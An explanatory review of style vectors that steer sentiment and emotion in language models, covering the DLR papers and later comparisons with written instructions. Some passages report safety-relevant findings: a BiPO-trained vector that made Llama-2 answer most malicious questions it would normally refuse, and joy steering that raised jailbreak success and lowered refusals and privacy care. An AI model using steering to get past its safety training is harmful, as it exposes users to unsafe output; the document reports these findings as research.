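# Style vectors for steering sentiment and emotion in language models

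## What a style vector is and two ways to compute one

A style vector is a list of numbers used to change the tone of what a language model writes. Adding it to the numbers the model computes as it writes makes the text more positive, angrier or more joyful, depending on the vector. Konen, Jentzsch and six colleagues, all at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), introduced the method in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, published in March 2024 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

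The DLR team wanted conversational assistants that adapt to a user's mood as well as to the question. Written instructions give rather coarse control over tone. A user can ask for a "negative" or an "extremely negative" answer, but those words don't specify how much the two should differ. With a style vector, an operator can adjust the style through a single number, without retraining the model. In the paper's example, the model answers "How is the weather?" with "The weather is great!" when the vector for positive sentiment is applied. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same institute, defines style as the manner of saying something, apart from its content. This definition includes emotion, sentiment, politeness and formality.

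### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of processing steps called layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. The model uses the last token's activation from the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

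In Alpaca-7B, the model that the DLR team used in 2024, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. A single number seldom has a recognisable meaning, but directions in the space of activations sometimes do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the properties for which researchers have found such directions. The whole method is based on the premise that if positive sentiment corresponds to a direction, pushing an activation in that direction should make the text more positive.

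Steering means changing a model's output while the model runs. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes, and a written instruction changes only the text that the model receives. Text style transfer rewrites an existing text in another style, whereas steering shapes a new answer as the model generates it. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) sort the available methods by where they intervene: the weights, the prompt, the vectors that represent the input tokens, the activations, or the final choice of the next token. Style vectors act on the activations. Methods of this kind usually need less data than fine-tuning, and an operator can combine them with written instructions.

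### The steering rule

The rule itself is one line of arithmetic:

new activation = old activation + λ × style vector

While the model generates its answer, the program adds a style vector, multiplied by a factor λ (lambda), to the activation at each chosen layer. Every layer has its own style vector, with as many numbers as the activation at that layer, so the two are added number by number. The factor λ sets the steering strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, and larger values steer it more strongly. Diallo and colleagues compare λ to a fader on a mixing desk, but the comparison holds only over a limited range, because too large a value turns the output into nonsense.

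λ has no natural unit. Its effect depends on how long the style vector is and on how many layers receive it. Konen and colleagues steered at layers 18 to 20 and printed examples with λ around 1. Diallo and colleagues steered a different model at all of its layers and stopped at 0.35, since stronger steering often wrecked the text. A λ of 0.3 in one paper therefore says nothing about a λ of 0.3 in the other.

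The DLR team compared two ways to find the style vector, one that optimises vectors and one that only records activations.

### Training-based style vectors

The first way builds on Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They wondered whether a model already contains what it needs to produce any given sentence, so that the right push would be enough to bring the sentence out. Their procedure looks for that push:

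1. Freeze the model, so that its weights cannot change.
2. Pick one target sentence and fill a vector with random numbers.
3. Give the model an empty prompt, add the vector to the activations at a chosen layer, and measure how probable the model makes the target sentence.
4. Adjust the numbers in the vector so that the sentence becomes more probable, and go back to step 3.

The procedure searches for the vector z that maximises the sum over t of log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, z), where x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of the target sentence. Only z changes during the search. The result is a steering vector for that one sentence.

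Subramani and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small model with 117 million weights and 12 layers. When they added the vector at layer 6 or 7, the model reproduced the target sentences with a BLEU score above 99. (BLEU measures the overlap in wording between two texts, and 100 is a perfect match.) The score fell to 34 when they added the vector before the first layer and to 7 when they added it after the last one.

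They then turned from sentences to style. From Yelp restaurant reviews they took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, found a steering vector for each, and averaged the vectors within each group. Subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives an offset that points from negative to positive. To rewrite a sentence, they added a multiple of this offset to the sentence's own steering vector:

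vector for the new sentence = vector for the old sentence + λ × (target average − source average)

With λ at 1.0, "the desserts were very bland" came out unchanged. At 1.5, it became "the desserts were very tasty". When steered toward negative sentiment, "The taste is excellent!" broke down into repetitions about a bitter taste at 1.5 and became "the taste is unpleasant" only at 2.0.

Konen and colleagues saw two obstacles to using this in a chatbot. The arithmetic starts from the steering vector of the old sentence, so a program would have to run a new optimisation for every answer it shifts. It also requires knowing the source style, and n styles give n × (n − 1) ordered pairs of source and target, or 30 offsets for six emotions. These offsets are easy to compute, because each is the difference between two of the same six averages, and half of them are the other half with the sign reversed.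 Not knowing the source style is a more serious problem, because nobody has labelled the answer a model is about to give, and it may have no clear emotion.

The DLR team's change removes both obstacles. They still optimise one steering vector per labelled sentence, but they no longer shift one sentence into another. For the joy vector, they average the steering vectors of all joyful sentences and subtract the average of the steering vectors of all other sentences, whatever their emotion:

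style vector for s = average for style s − average for all other styles

The method uses the average over everything else in place of the unknown source style. The program can then add the result to the model's activations for any prompt. The team searched with Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, using a learning rate (the size of the adjustments) of 0.01. Each search ended when the model produced the target sentence or after 400 epochs (rounds of adjustment).

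Each steering vector comes from a search that starts with an empty prompt and rewards reproducing one exact sentence, including its content. For the method to work, averaging these vectors has to cancel the content and leave the style, and the result has to work on a model that is answering a question. The evidence from 2022 gives only partial support. Subramani and colleagues found eight steering vectors for the same sentence from eight random starts, and the average of the eight still reproduced the sentence almost perfectly. Averaging vectors for different sentences assumes much more. The same researchers drew 24 new vectors at random, using the mean and spread of 4,000 steering vectors from Yelp sentences, and only 5 of them produced complete sentences. The rest produced single words or fragments, so a vector can resemble good steering vectors in each component and still be useless.

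### Activation-based style vectors

The second way needs no optimisation. Konen and colleagues took the idea from Turner and colleagues' activation addition, which subtracts the activations for one short prompt from those for another ("Love" minus "Hate"). They extended it from single pairs of prompts to classes of labelled sentences.

The program runs every labelled sentence through the model once and records the activations at each layer. It then averages the activations of the joyful sentences and subtracts the average for all the other sentences. The formula is the same as before, but it uses recorded activations instead of optimised vectors. This method needs one pass per sentence rather than a search of up to 400 rounds, so it takes far less compute than the first.

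A sentence of ten tokens has ten activations at each layer, and Konen and colleagues do not say in the paper whether they kept the last one, averaged all ten or did something else. Anyone who wants to repeat the work has to check their released code.

The subtraction is an example of a general method called the difference of means. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes it as commonly used and lightweight, and computes its vectors from only 50 texts that show a concept and 50 that do not. Joyful sentences differ from one another in topic, length and grammar, and averaging removes much of that variation. The subtraction then removes what they share with the other sentences. Joy should remain after both steps, but so will anything else that sets the joyful sentences apart. If most of them were about food and the others were not, the vector would represent food as well as joy.

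The recipe also assumes, as Konen and colleagues state, that a model given text in some style adapts to that style internally when it produces output. This assumption is needed because the program records activations while the model reads but adds the vector while the model writes. It is not obviously true. A model could register that a customer's letter is angry and still draft a calm reply, in which case the recorded activations would represent the letter's anger without any tendency to write angrily. Detecting a style in the activations therefore doesn't prove that adding the vector will produce that style. Only generating steered text can test this, and Konen and colleagues went on to do so.

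### A worked example

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses only two so that the calculation is easy to follow. The activations of some joyful sentences average (3, 1). The other sentences are three angry ones, whose activations average (1, 2), and one sad one, whose activation is (0, 0).

The 2024 formula averages all the other sentences together. Anger counts three times and sadness once, so the average is (3 × 1 + 0, 3 × 2 + 0) ÷ 4 = (0.75, 1.5). Subtracting this from (3, 1) gives a joy vector of (2.25, −0.5). Diallo and colleagues first average within each emotion and then average the results, so anger and sadness count equally. The average for the other emotions is then (0.5, 1), and the joy vector is (2.5, 0).

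Now let the model be in the middle of an answer, with an activation of (1, 1), and steer it towards joy at λ = 0.4:

| Treatment of the other sentences | Their average | Joy vector | Activation after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all sentences (Konen and colleagues) | (0.75, 1.5) | (2.25, −0.5) | (1.9, 0.8) |
| Average the emotions' averages (Diallo and colleagues) | (0.5, 1) | (2.5, 0) | (2.0, 1.0) |

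Both vectors raise the first number, which is high for joy. The pooled vector also lowers the second number, which is high for anger, because angry sentences dominate the pool. It therefore steers towards joy and away from anger in particular. The other vector does not change the second number.

These two vectors point in different directions, so changing λ cannot turn one into the other. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a third option, a common heuristic that subtracts the average of the whole dataset, including the target sentences. With four joyful sentences in the example, the overall average is (1.875, 1.25) and the joy vector is (1.125, −0.25). This vector points in the same direction as the pooled vector but is half as long, so doubling λ compensates exactly.

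The pooled and averaged versions are identical when there are only two styles, such as positive and negative, or when all the other classes are the same size. Emotion classes are rarely the same size. Diallo and colleagues computed their vectors from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled by emotion, which they reduced to six basic emotions and a neutral class. Joy has 19,440 comments and neutral 17,716, while disgust has 881 and fear 814. If they had pooled the other comments to compute the fear vector, joy and neutral would have made up 70% of the comparison and disgust less than 2%. The vector would mostly have captured how fearful comments differ from joyful and neutral ones, and that difference probably includes much of the general unpleasantness that fear shares with disgust. Equal weighting gives each of the six other classes a sixth of the comparison, so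 more of this shared unpleasantness cancels out. However, it also gives the 881 disgust comments as much total weight as the 19,440 joy comments, so any oddities in the smaller set affect the vector more than they would with pooling.

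## The 2024 experiments on Alpaca-7B

Konen and colleagues tested both kinds of style vector on Alpaca-7B, an open instruction-following model with the same architecture as Meta's LLaMA-7B. Few researchers had steered anything beyond GPT-2 at the time. The team compared how much computation the two methods needed, used probes to measure how much style information the vectors contained, and then steered the model and scored its answers.

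### Data and cost

The sentiment vectors came from Yelp restaurant reviews labelled positive or negative. For emotion, the team kept about 5,000 GoEmotions comments that clearly fitted one of six basic emotions: sadness, joy, fear, anger, surprise or disgust. They used a third dataset, which pairs lines of Shakespeare with modern translations, to test the method on a writing style rather than a feeling.

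Training was so slow that the team had to use only samples of up to 50 characters and search for vectors only at layers 18, 19 and 20, which had worked best in a trial on a smaller subset. Afterwards they kept only vectors with a loss below 5, where the loss measures how improbable the model still finds the target sentence. Vectors with a higher loss tended to produce ungrammatical text.

| Dataset | Samples available | Training time on one A100 GPU | Usable trained vectors per layer |
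|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 542,000 | 150 hours | 470 |
| Shakespeare | 18,395 per style | 150 hours | 491 |
| GoEmotions | 5,000 | about 100 hours | 89 |

Recording activations took at most 8 hours per dataset and covered every sample, whatever its length. For GoEmotions, this was less than 6 seconds per comment, while training took about 67 minutes for each comment that yielded a usable vector. The 89 comments with usable vectors were spread across six emotions, an average of about 15 each, with especially few for disgust and surprise.

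### Probing the vectors

The probes are simple classifiers that predict a sentence's style from its vector. The team measured them by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the Yelp data, AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive review as more positive than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On Yelp, activations gave an AUC of at least 0.97 from the third layer onwards and were almost perfect at layers 18 to 20. The trained vectors did less well. The Shakespeare data were harder, with a best AUC of 0.96 for activations and 0.80 for trained vectors. Konen and colleagues saw these results as support for steering at layers 18 to 20, but the support is weak because almost every layer did well on Yelp. The choice of layers is therefore based mainly on the earlier trial.

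On GoEmotions, by contrast, the trained vectors reached 0.82 at layer 19, while activations from the same 89 comments reached only 0.74. Activations did better, at 0.90, only when the team used about 2,000 comments. The team warned that the small-sample result could be a statistical anomaly. Layers 18 and 20 gave the same ranking, but that does little to rule out an anomaly because the samples are so few and so similar from layer to layer.

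### Steering the answers

The team wrote 99 prompts to test steering. Fifty were factual, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 were subjective, such as "What do German bread rolls taste like?" The team expected steering to affect mainly the subjective prompts. A few of those, such as a request for a muffin recipe and a question about how caterpillars turn into butterflies, leave little room for feeling, so the averages may understate the effect on open questions.

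VADER, a rule-based sentiment analyser, scored the answers for positivity and negativity. A classifier from the RoBERTa family of language models, which are often used to classify text, scored them for emotion. For comparison, the team also ran the model without a vector and instead added "Write the answer in a [...] manner" to the prompt, with the style's name in the gap.

Both kinds of vector shifted the sentiment of subjective answers, and the activation-based ones had the stronger effect. Steering worked better towards positive sentiment than towards negative. With activation-based vectors built from all the GoEmotions samples, the score for the target emotion also rose notably. The written instruction barely changed sentiment but had a much stronger effect on emotion.

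The tone of answers to factual prompts hardly changed in either experiment. Konen and colleagues consider this an advantage, since steering should not make an assistant's factual answers emotional. But they scored only tone, so the results don't show whether the answers stayed correct.

The printed examples show the effect more clearly than the averages. Asked for an anecdote about a vacation, the model described a relaxing beach trip with the family when steered towards positive sentiment at λ = 1. When steered towards negative sentiment at the same strength, it described a beach trip on which the narrator suffered racist abuse and a physical attack. The vector changed the events of the story as well as its tone, which is harmless in an invented anecdote but would be a problem in an answer meant to be factual.

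The emotion vectors sometimes had subtler effects. When the team asked the model how to respond to a rude customer, steering towards joy at λ = 0.8 produced an apology and an offer of help. Steering towards anger also produced an offer of help, but with the added line "you must treat me with respect". Both replies are usable, although the first is more courteous than joyful.

The Shakespeare vector turned a definition of happiness into a long sentence about a soul "freed from the bondage of sorrow". This took a steering strength of λ = 1.6, compared with 0.8 for the example in modern English. Konen and colleagues presume that the model tolerates less steering towards modern English because its normal style is already close to it.

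### Repeated words and restaurant talk

When λ was too large, the model began to repeat itself. Steered towards sadness at λ = 1, it described a fictional character as "an elderly woman with a sadly sadly sadly" and kept repeating the word. The team saw this especially with training-based vectors. They found no general threshold for λ, because the value at which repetition began depended on the prompt and the style.

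Such failures can still score well on the automatic measures. VADER relies heavily on a list of words rated for sentiment, so "great great great" counts as very positive. The emotion classifier has a similar weakness. Training-based emotion vectors seemed to work on most emotions, but the team read the texts and found that many of the high scores came from repeated keywords. A rising curve in the paper's plots is therefore good evidence of successful steering only at strengths where the model still writes proper sentences.

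The Yelp vectors also brought some of the reviews' subject matter into the model's output. The model, steered towards positive sentiment at λ = 1.2 and asked about a typical family's day in 1980, wrote of "great food, fun and memorable moments" and praised breakfast, lunch and dinner. This is a little surprising, because both classes consist of restaurant reviews and the subtraction should remove what they share. Perhaps happy customers write more about the food and unhappy ones more about the service.

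An example in Appendix B of the paper is described as steering a headphone review towards negative sentiment, but the outputs are positive. At λ = 0 the reviewer is "very pleased" with the headphones. At 0.6 the review ends with "Highly recommended!", at 1.2 it begins with "I love the pair of headphones you got!", and at 1.9 it consists of the word "great" repeated. The team most likely printed the positive vector's output by mistake. The example illustrates the collapse at high λ but is not evidence for negative steering.

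### The two methods on equal data

Konen and colleagues conclude that activation-based vectors are preferable to trained ones for both performance and efficiency. They are clearly more efficient, but their performance is harder to judge because the activation-based vectors in the main emotion experiment used every available comment, while training had produced usable vectors for only 89 comments.

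To make the comparison fairer, the team also built activation-based vectors from the same 89 comments. These steered answers to the subjective prompts poorly. The answers leaned towards joy whatever the target emotion, and the disgust vector did not seem to work at all. The training-based vectors raised the scores for every emotion except disgust and surprise, but from λ = 0.75 upwards the output was mostly repeated keywords.

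The team attributes both failures to the small sample, which is plausible. This explanation also implies that much of the advantage of activation-based emotion vectors comes from the amount of data available, since one can record thousands of activations in the time it takes to train a handful of vectors. A recorded activation is not clearly a better guide to an emotion than a trained vector for the same sentence, and the GoEmotions probe results are slightly better for trained vectors.

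Most users are limited by compute rather than by the number of sentences they have, so it is also fair to compare the methods on equal compute, where recording activations does far better than training vectors. The matched sample may also have put activations at a disadvantage, since it contained only short comments for which training had succeeded. The Shakespeare result supports this more favourable view of activations, since they outperformed the trained vectors in the probes there even on the same sentences.

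### Vectors trained for a different purpose

The 2024 training method does not optimize vectors to change answers in useful ways. Later researchers trained vectors directly for steering and got quite different results.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, trained a single vector on many questions, each with one answer that shows the desired behaviour and one that shows the opposite. Their method, BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization), looks for the vector v that maximises the average of

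log σ(d × β × (gain for the desired answer − gain for the opposite answer))

Here, "gain" is the increase in an answer's log-probability when the program adds d × v to the activations. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the steered model may move from the original. At each step the program sets d to 1 or −1 at random. When d is −1, it subtracts the vector and rewards the opposite answer, which trains the same vector to steer in both directions.

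Cao and colleagues compared BiPO with two methods that average activation differences, using Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4 rated how strongly the answers showed traits such as seeking power or wealth, and BiPO shifted the ratings further in both directions. The gap was largest on harmful requests. With a BiPO vector, Llama-2 gave helpful answers to 73% of malicious questions that it would normally refuse, compared with 0% with the averaged vectors.

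They attribute the weakness of averaging to the difference between a model reading text and writing it. One multiple-choice question asks whether to keep some buried gold without telling the authorities. The researchers appended "(A)", meaning yes, and let the model continue with the averaged vector applied, but it advised against keeping the gold. The activation recorded at "(A)" evidently did not represent an inclination to act on that answer. Activation-based style vectors depend on a similar assumption, that activations recorded as a model reads text can make it write in that style. Tone may be an easier case than misconduct, though, because chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests but not to avoid cheerful or sad answers.

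Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested many methods on a much larger scale in *AXBENCH*. Their benchmark covers 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, both open models from Google. For each concept, the methods had 72 example answers that contained it and 72 that did not. The benchmark separately measures how well a method detects a concept in a text and how well it steers a model to include it.

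Difference of means was among the best methods at detection, with an average AUC of 0.942. It was far behind at steering, where it scored 0.239 and written instructions scored 0.894, the best result. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. The score is zero if any rating is zero, so an answer that endlessly repeats a keyword gets a zero.

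A linear probe's direction detected concepts almost as well as difference of means, with an AUC of 0.940, but scored only 0.098 when the researchers used it for steering. High AUCs like those on Alpaca-7B are therefore weak evidence that a direction steers well.

Training a vector did not guarantee success either. Wu and colleagues also trained a vector for each concept to make the example answers more probable, and these vectors came last, at 0.026. Four months later, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), with the same lead author, used nearly the same method but varied the steering strength at random during training and searched systematically for good training settings. The average score rose to 0.650.

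The researchers' own method, RePS (reference-free preference steering), reached 0.720. Like BiPO, it compares a steered answer with an ordinary one, but it doesn't hold the model close to its original behaviour. It also gives extra weight to steered answers that the original model finds improbable. For the opposite effect, RePS removes the vector's direction from the activations and rewards the ordinary answer.

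| Method | Average AxBench steering score on Gemma-2 (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.894 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.720 |
| Vector trained on example answers, varied strength | 0.650 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Vector trained with BiPO | 0.192 |
| Vector trained on example answers, first version | 0.026 |

BiPO, which had beaten averaging in the tests by Cao and colleagues, scored below difference of means in three of the four settings. Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause is BiPO's tie to the original model. BiPO discourages answers that are very improbable under that model, but AxBench often requires drastic changes, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. A change of tone is usually less drastic, so BiPO's poor result may not apply to style vectors.

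Written instructions scored higher than the RePS vectors in three of the four Gemma-2 settings and on the larger Gemma-3 models, with 12 billion weights (1.486 to 1.230) and 27 billion (1.547 to 1.269). These instructions were stronger than the one in the 2024 experiments. A language model wrote a separate prompt for each concept, sometimes with examples, whereas the DLR team added the same short sentence every time. The small effect of that sentence on sentiment is therefore weak evidence of what a carefully written instruction could do.

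Most AxBench concepts are topics rather than tones, but some other evidence is more directly about style. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) argues that trained vectors steer better than differences of means and degrade the text less. He cites BiPO, RePS and his own companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, which included positive sentiment among its steering tasks.

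Hewitt's main experiment, however, gives a reason for caution about trained vectors. He trained a single vector to steer towards four different tasks, one of them negative sentiment, depending on how strongly he applied it. He designed the vector to do this, but it shows that increasing the strength λ can change what a trained vector does instead of intensifying the same effect. Anyone who wants smooth control over tone therefore has to test a trained vector across the whole range of strengths.

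Training also has practical drawbacks. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* reports 72 runs to find good settings for each combination of method and objective on the Gemma-2 models. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), stronger control comes with more complicated training, less interpretable vectors and more settings to tune.

The 2024 experiments give a good reason to prefer recorded activations to sentence-by-sentence training, which is slow and yields few usable vectors. They don't show that recording works better than training in general, because the DLR team never trained a vector to change the style of an answer. On AxBench, vectors trained for steering with RePS scored about three times as high as differences of means. Nobody has yet repeated the Alpaca-7B comparison with such vectors on the same emotions and prompts, so the size of their advantage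 for emotional tone is unknown.

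## Later tests with human readers and against written instructions

In the 2024 experiments, software scored all the answers, and the only written instruction was one short sentence. Later researchers used newer models, asked human readers which emotions they noticed, and compared the vectors against stronger written instructions.

### What readers noticed

Diallo and colleagues ran the human study at DLR. They used an "uncensored" variant of Meta's Llama-3-8B, which had responded better to steering than the standard version in preliminary tests, and added activation-based vectors at every layer. For each of 19 prompts, such as "Come up with a fairy tale", the model wrote texts for six target emotions at eight steering strengths, from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05.

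The 190 raters were native English speakers who had passed a short test on recognising emotions in text. Each rater read all 48 texts for one prompt in random order, and each prompt had ten raters. They rated each text from 0 to 7 on how strongly it conveyed each of the six emotions and on how comprehensible it was.

| Target emotion | Average rating at λ = 0 | λ = 0.15 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
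| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 3.83 |

Joy ratings peaked at 4.63 when λ was 0.30. They rose less than ratings of disgust or fear, partly because the unsteered texts were already mildly joyful. The surprise vector did not work, and ratings of surprise fell from 1.47 to 1.18. The large rises are unlikely to be due to chance, because each rater saw the same unsteered text six times and its average joy rating varied only between 2.39 and 2.57.

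Diallo and colleagues found that texts stayed clear up to a λ of about 0.15 and deteriorated beyond that. With the disgust vector, comprehensibility fell from 5.83 to 4.97 at λ = 0.20 and to 2.77 at 0.35, so the texts that conveyed the most disgust were also hard to understand. At 0.15, the target emotions had risen by only 0.7 to 1.3 points on the seven-point scale. Strengthening the emotion further reduces clarity by an amount that depends on the emotion. A limit of 0.15 is rather cautious for fear, because the fear vector had about 80% of its full effect at 0.25, where comprehensibility was still 5.22, compared with 5.79 without steering.

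Steering toward one negative emotion also raised ratings for others. At λ = 0.25, the disgust vector raised anger ratings to 2.97, slightly higher than the 2.95 reached with the anger vector. The anger vector also made texts seem more disgusted, and the fear vector made them seem sadder. Diallo and colleagues attribute this to human perception, in which unpleasant emotions often overlap. The vectors may also be partly responsible, since many angry Reddit comments presumably express disgust too. The team did not report ratings of angry texts written by people, which would help separate the two explanations.

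In the examples that Diallo and colleagues print, steering changes the facts as well as the phrasing, although they compare style to a filter that changes only the phrasing. Without steering, the model describes a 1980s family that wakes to bacon and toast, with a father who works in an office. At λ = 0.2 towards anger, the children wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones. At λ = 0.35 towards sadness, the father works in a factory and the children feel unloved. The "angry" text mostly describes things that might anger a reader, and its tone is not particularly angry.

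### The study's statistics

Diallo and colleagues claim in their abstract that moderate steering reliably amplifies emotions, citing effect sizes of 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear. These are partial eta squared values, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. However, they measure the effect of the choice of target emotion, averaged over all steering strengths. The values for steering strength itself are 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear.

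The lower figures have the opposite problem, because they average the disgust ratings over all six vectors, although only one was meant to produce disgust. The interaction between emotion and strength is more informative, because it measures whether the effect of λ depends on which vector the team used. It is 0.238 for disgust, 0.179 for fear and only 0.013 for surprise. All these effects are statistically significant, including those for surprise, so significance alone doesn't show that a vector worked as intended.

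The abstract gives an average correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic "quality ratings", but in the body of the paper this figure is for ratings of emotional intensity. For comprehensibility, the paper reports only that the human and automatic ratings begin to fall at about the same steering strength.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only eight pairs of averages per emotion, one for each steering strength. Two rising curves can also correlate strongly even if one rises much further than the other. When the team steered towards anger, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score passed 0.5. The correlation for anger was still 0.758. An automatic classifier can therefore show that an emotion is increasing, but it is a poor guide to how strong the emotion is or which of two similar emotions a reader will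 perceive.

Individual readers also disagreed with one another. For the five emotions where steering worked, the reliability of a single person's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging over ten people raised it to between 0.71 and 0.87. The average effects are reliable, but a chatbot usually has one reader at a time, who may not notice a small change in λ.

Diallo and colleagues attribute the more consistent steering to the change from Alpaca to Llama 3. But they also changed the prompts, the number of steered layers and the way they averaged the other emotions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new model. The raters also didn't see any text generated from written instructions, so it is unknown whether an instruction would have conveyed the same emotions more clearly.

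### Vectors against written instructions

In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) compared steering vectors with written instructions, using automatic scoring. They tested the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same emotions and type of classifier as the 2024 experiments, and with 50 of the same factual and subjective prompts. They built each difference-of-means vector from 500 sentences with the target emotion and 500 with other emotions. For the written instructions, they told the model to respond "as if you are feeling" the emotion and to express it clearly, which is more emphatic than the 2024 wording.

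An answer counted as a success if the classifier gave the target emotion a score above 0.5. A language model rated fluency from 0 to 2, and unsteered answers scored 1.90.

| Emotion | Success with vector | Success with instruction | Fluency with vector | Fluency with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.38 | 1.16 | 1.84 |
| Sadness | 0.74 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 1.82 |
| Fear | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.62 | 1.34 |
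| Anger | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Disgust | 0.42 | 0.98 | 1.14 | 1.82 |
| Surprise | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.78 |

On average, the instruction succeeded more often than the vector (0.69 versus 0.53). With only 50 prompts, the margins of error reach 0.14, so the differences are clear only for joy, disgust and surprise. Answers were also less fluent with the vector than with the instruction for every emotion except fear. For fear, the instruction led the model to imitate a frightened stammer, which probably lowered the fluency score.

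There is some reason to doubt the vector's large lead on joy. When instructed to be joyful, the model named the painter of the Mona Lisa in capital letters, with squeals and bouncing. The classifier may have labeled outbursts like this as surprise. With the joy vector, the model joked about being a bot and never named Leonardo, so its response may count as joyful but doesn't answer the question.

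In one answer produced with the anger vector, the model declined to engage and added, "I understand that you are upset." It seems to have responded as if the user were angry, instead of writing angrily. This mismatch between responding to anger and expressing it may be greater in standard chat models, which have learned to calm angry users, than in the uncensored variant that the DLR team chose.

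The vectors had almost no effect on a second model, Google's gemma-7b-it. Their success rates were between 0 and 0.08, about the same as without steering, while the instruction's were between 0.68 and 0.98. Fluency with the vectors also stayed close to normal. This suggests that the strengths Guardieiro and colleagues tried, none above 1, were too low for this model, so the result is weak evidence about whether style vectors can work on it.

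Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compared more ways of prompting and steering. Their benchmark, PsySET, borrows tasks from psychology. The model describes its feelings, for example, or makes up a personal memory or completes an ambiguous situation, and GPT-4o then labels the emotion in the text. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with fluency and coherence rated from 1 to 5:

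| Method | Texts with the target emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, medium intensity | 74.6% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Plain instruction, high intensity | 77.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Instruction with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Difference of means at layers 16 and 17 | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Probe direction at all layers | 69.9% | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Both vectors in the table come from GoEmotions. The difference-of-means vector produced the target emotion exactly as often as the plain instruction but reduced the quality of the text. Adding examples to the instruction (few-shot prompting) worked much better than the vector. The researchers found the same overall pattern on three other models, including one with 70 billion weights.

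They also tested which tokens' activations to record, a detail missing from the 2024 paper. Using probe directions at the same two layers, they reached 74.5% by averaging over all tokens of a sentence and 61.5% by using only the last token. Probe directions steered about as well as differences of means here, although they had done much worse on AxBench.

Steering at all layers with the GoEmotions probe direction left barely readable text, as the table shows. Another all-layer vector produced the target emotion in 72.7% of texts with good fluency. But when the researchers asked the model to choose its current emotion from a list, it chose the target only 1.7% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the difference of means at two layers. The DLR study also steered at every layer, so its readers might have seen clearer texts if the team had used only a few middle layers. The evidence for this is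 indirect, because the all-layer vectors in the PsySET table came from probes.

### Control over intensity

Finer control was one of the original arguments for style vectors, and PsySET supports it. Instructions with words such as "slightly" or "intensely" produced roughly the same amount of emotion, whereas vectors produced steadily more as their strength increased. With a probe direction at layers 16 and 17, raising the strength from 3 to 5 increased the share of texts with the target emotion from 50.3% to 74.5%, but fluency fell from 4.8 to 4.3. Moving from a medium- to a high-intensity instruction increased the share by only three percentage points. However, the share measures how often GPT-4o recognised an emotion, which is not quite the same as how strong the emotion was.

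A small human comparison gave similar results. Five of the paper's authors each judged 200 pairs of texts for which expressed the target emotion more strongly. Few-shot prompts won most often, followed by vectors at layers 16 and 17. When both texts in a pair came from the same method at different intensities, the emotion strengthened more reliably with vectors than with prompts. The raters had a stake in the work but no obvious reason to favour prompts over vectors.

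Written instructions can also be given a numerical control. InstABoost, a method by Guardieiro and colleagues, increases the model's attention to the instruction by an amount the operator sets with a single number, so that the instruction has more influence on each new token. On the emotion tasks with Llama 3, this raised the instruction's average success from 0.69 to 0.88, and fluency stayed between 1.48 and 2.00. Like style vectors, InstABoost requires access to the model's internals, but it doesn't need labelled sentences.

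### Effects beyond tone

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also ran the steered model through TrustLLM, a collection of tests for safety, truthfulness, fairness, privacy and ethics. Steering toward joy made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) more likely to succeed. The model also refused fewer restricted requests, was less careful about privacy and showed more bias. Steering toward anger made its language more toxic but had little effect on bias. It also made the model slightly less likely to leak private information, perhaps because its answers were shorter and more often refusals. Both emotions made the model less likely to correct a false claim in a question.

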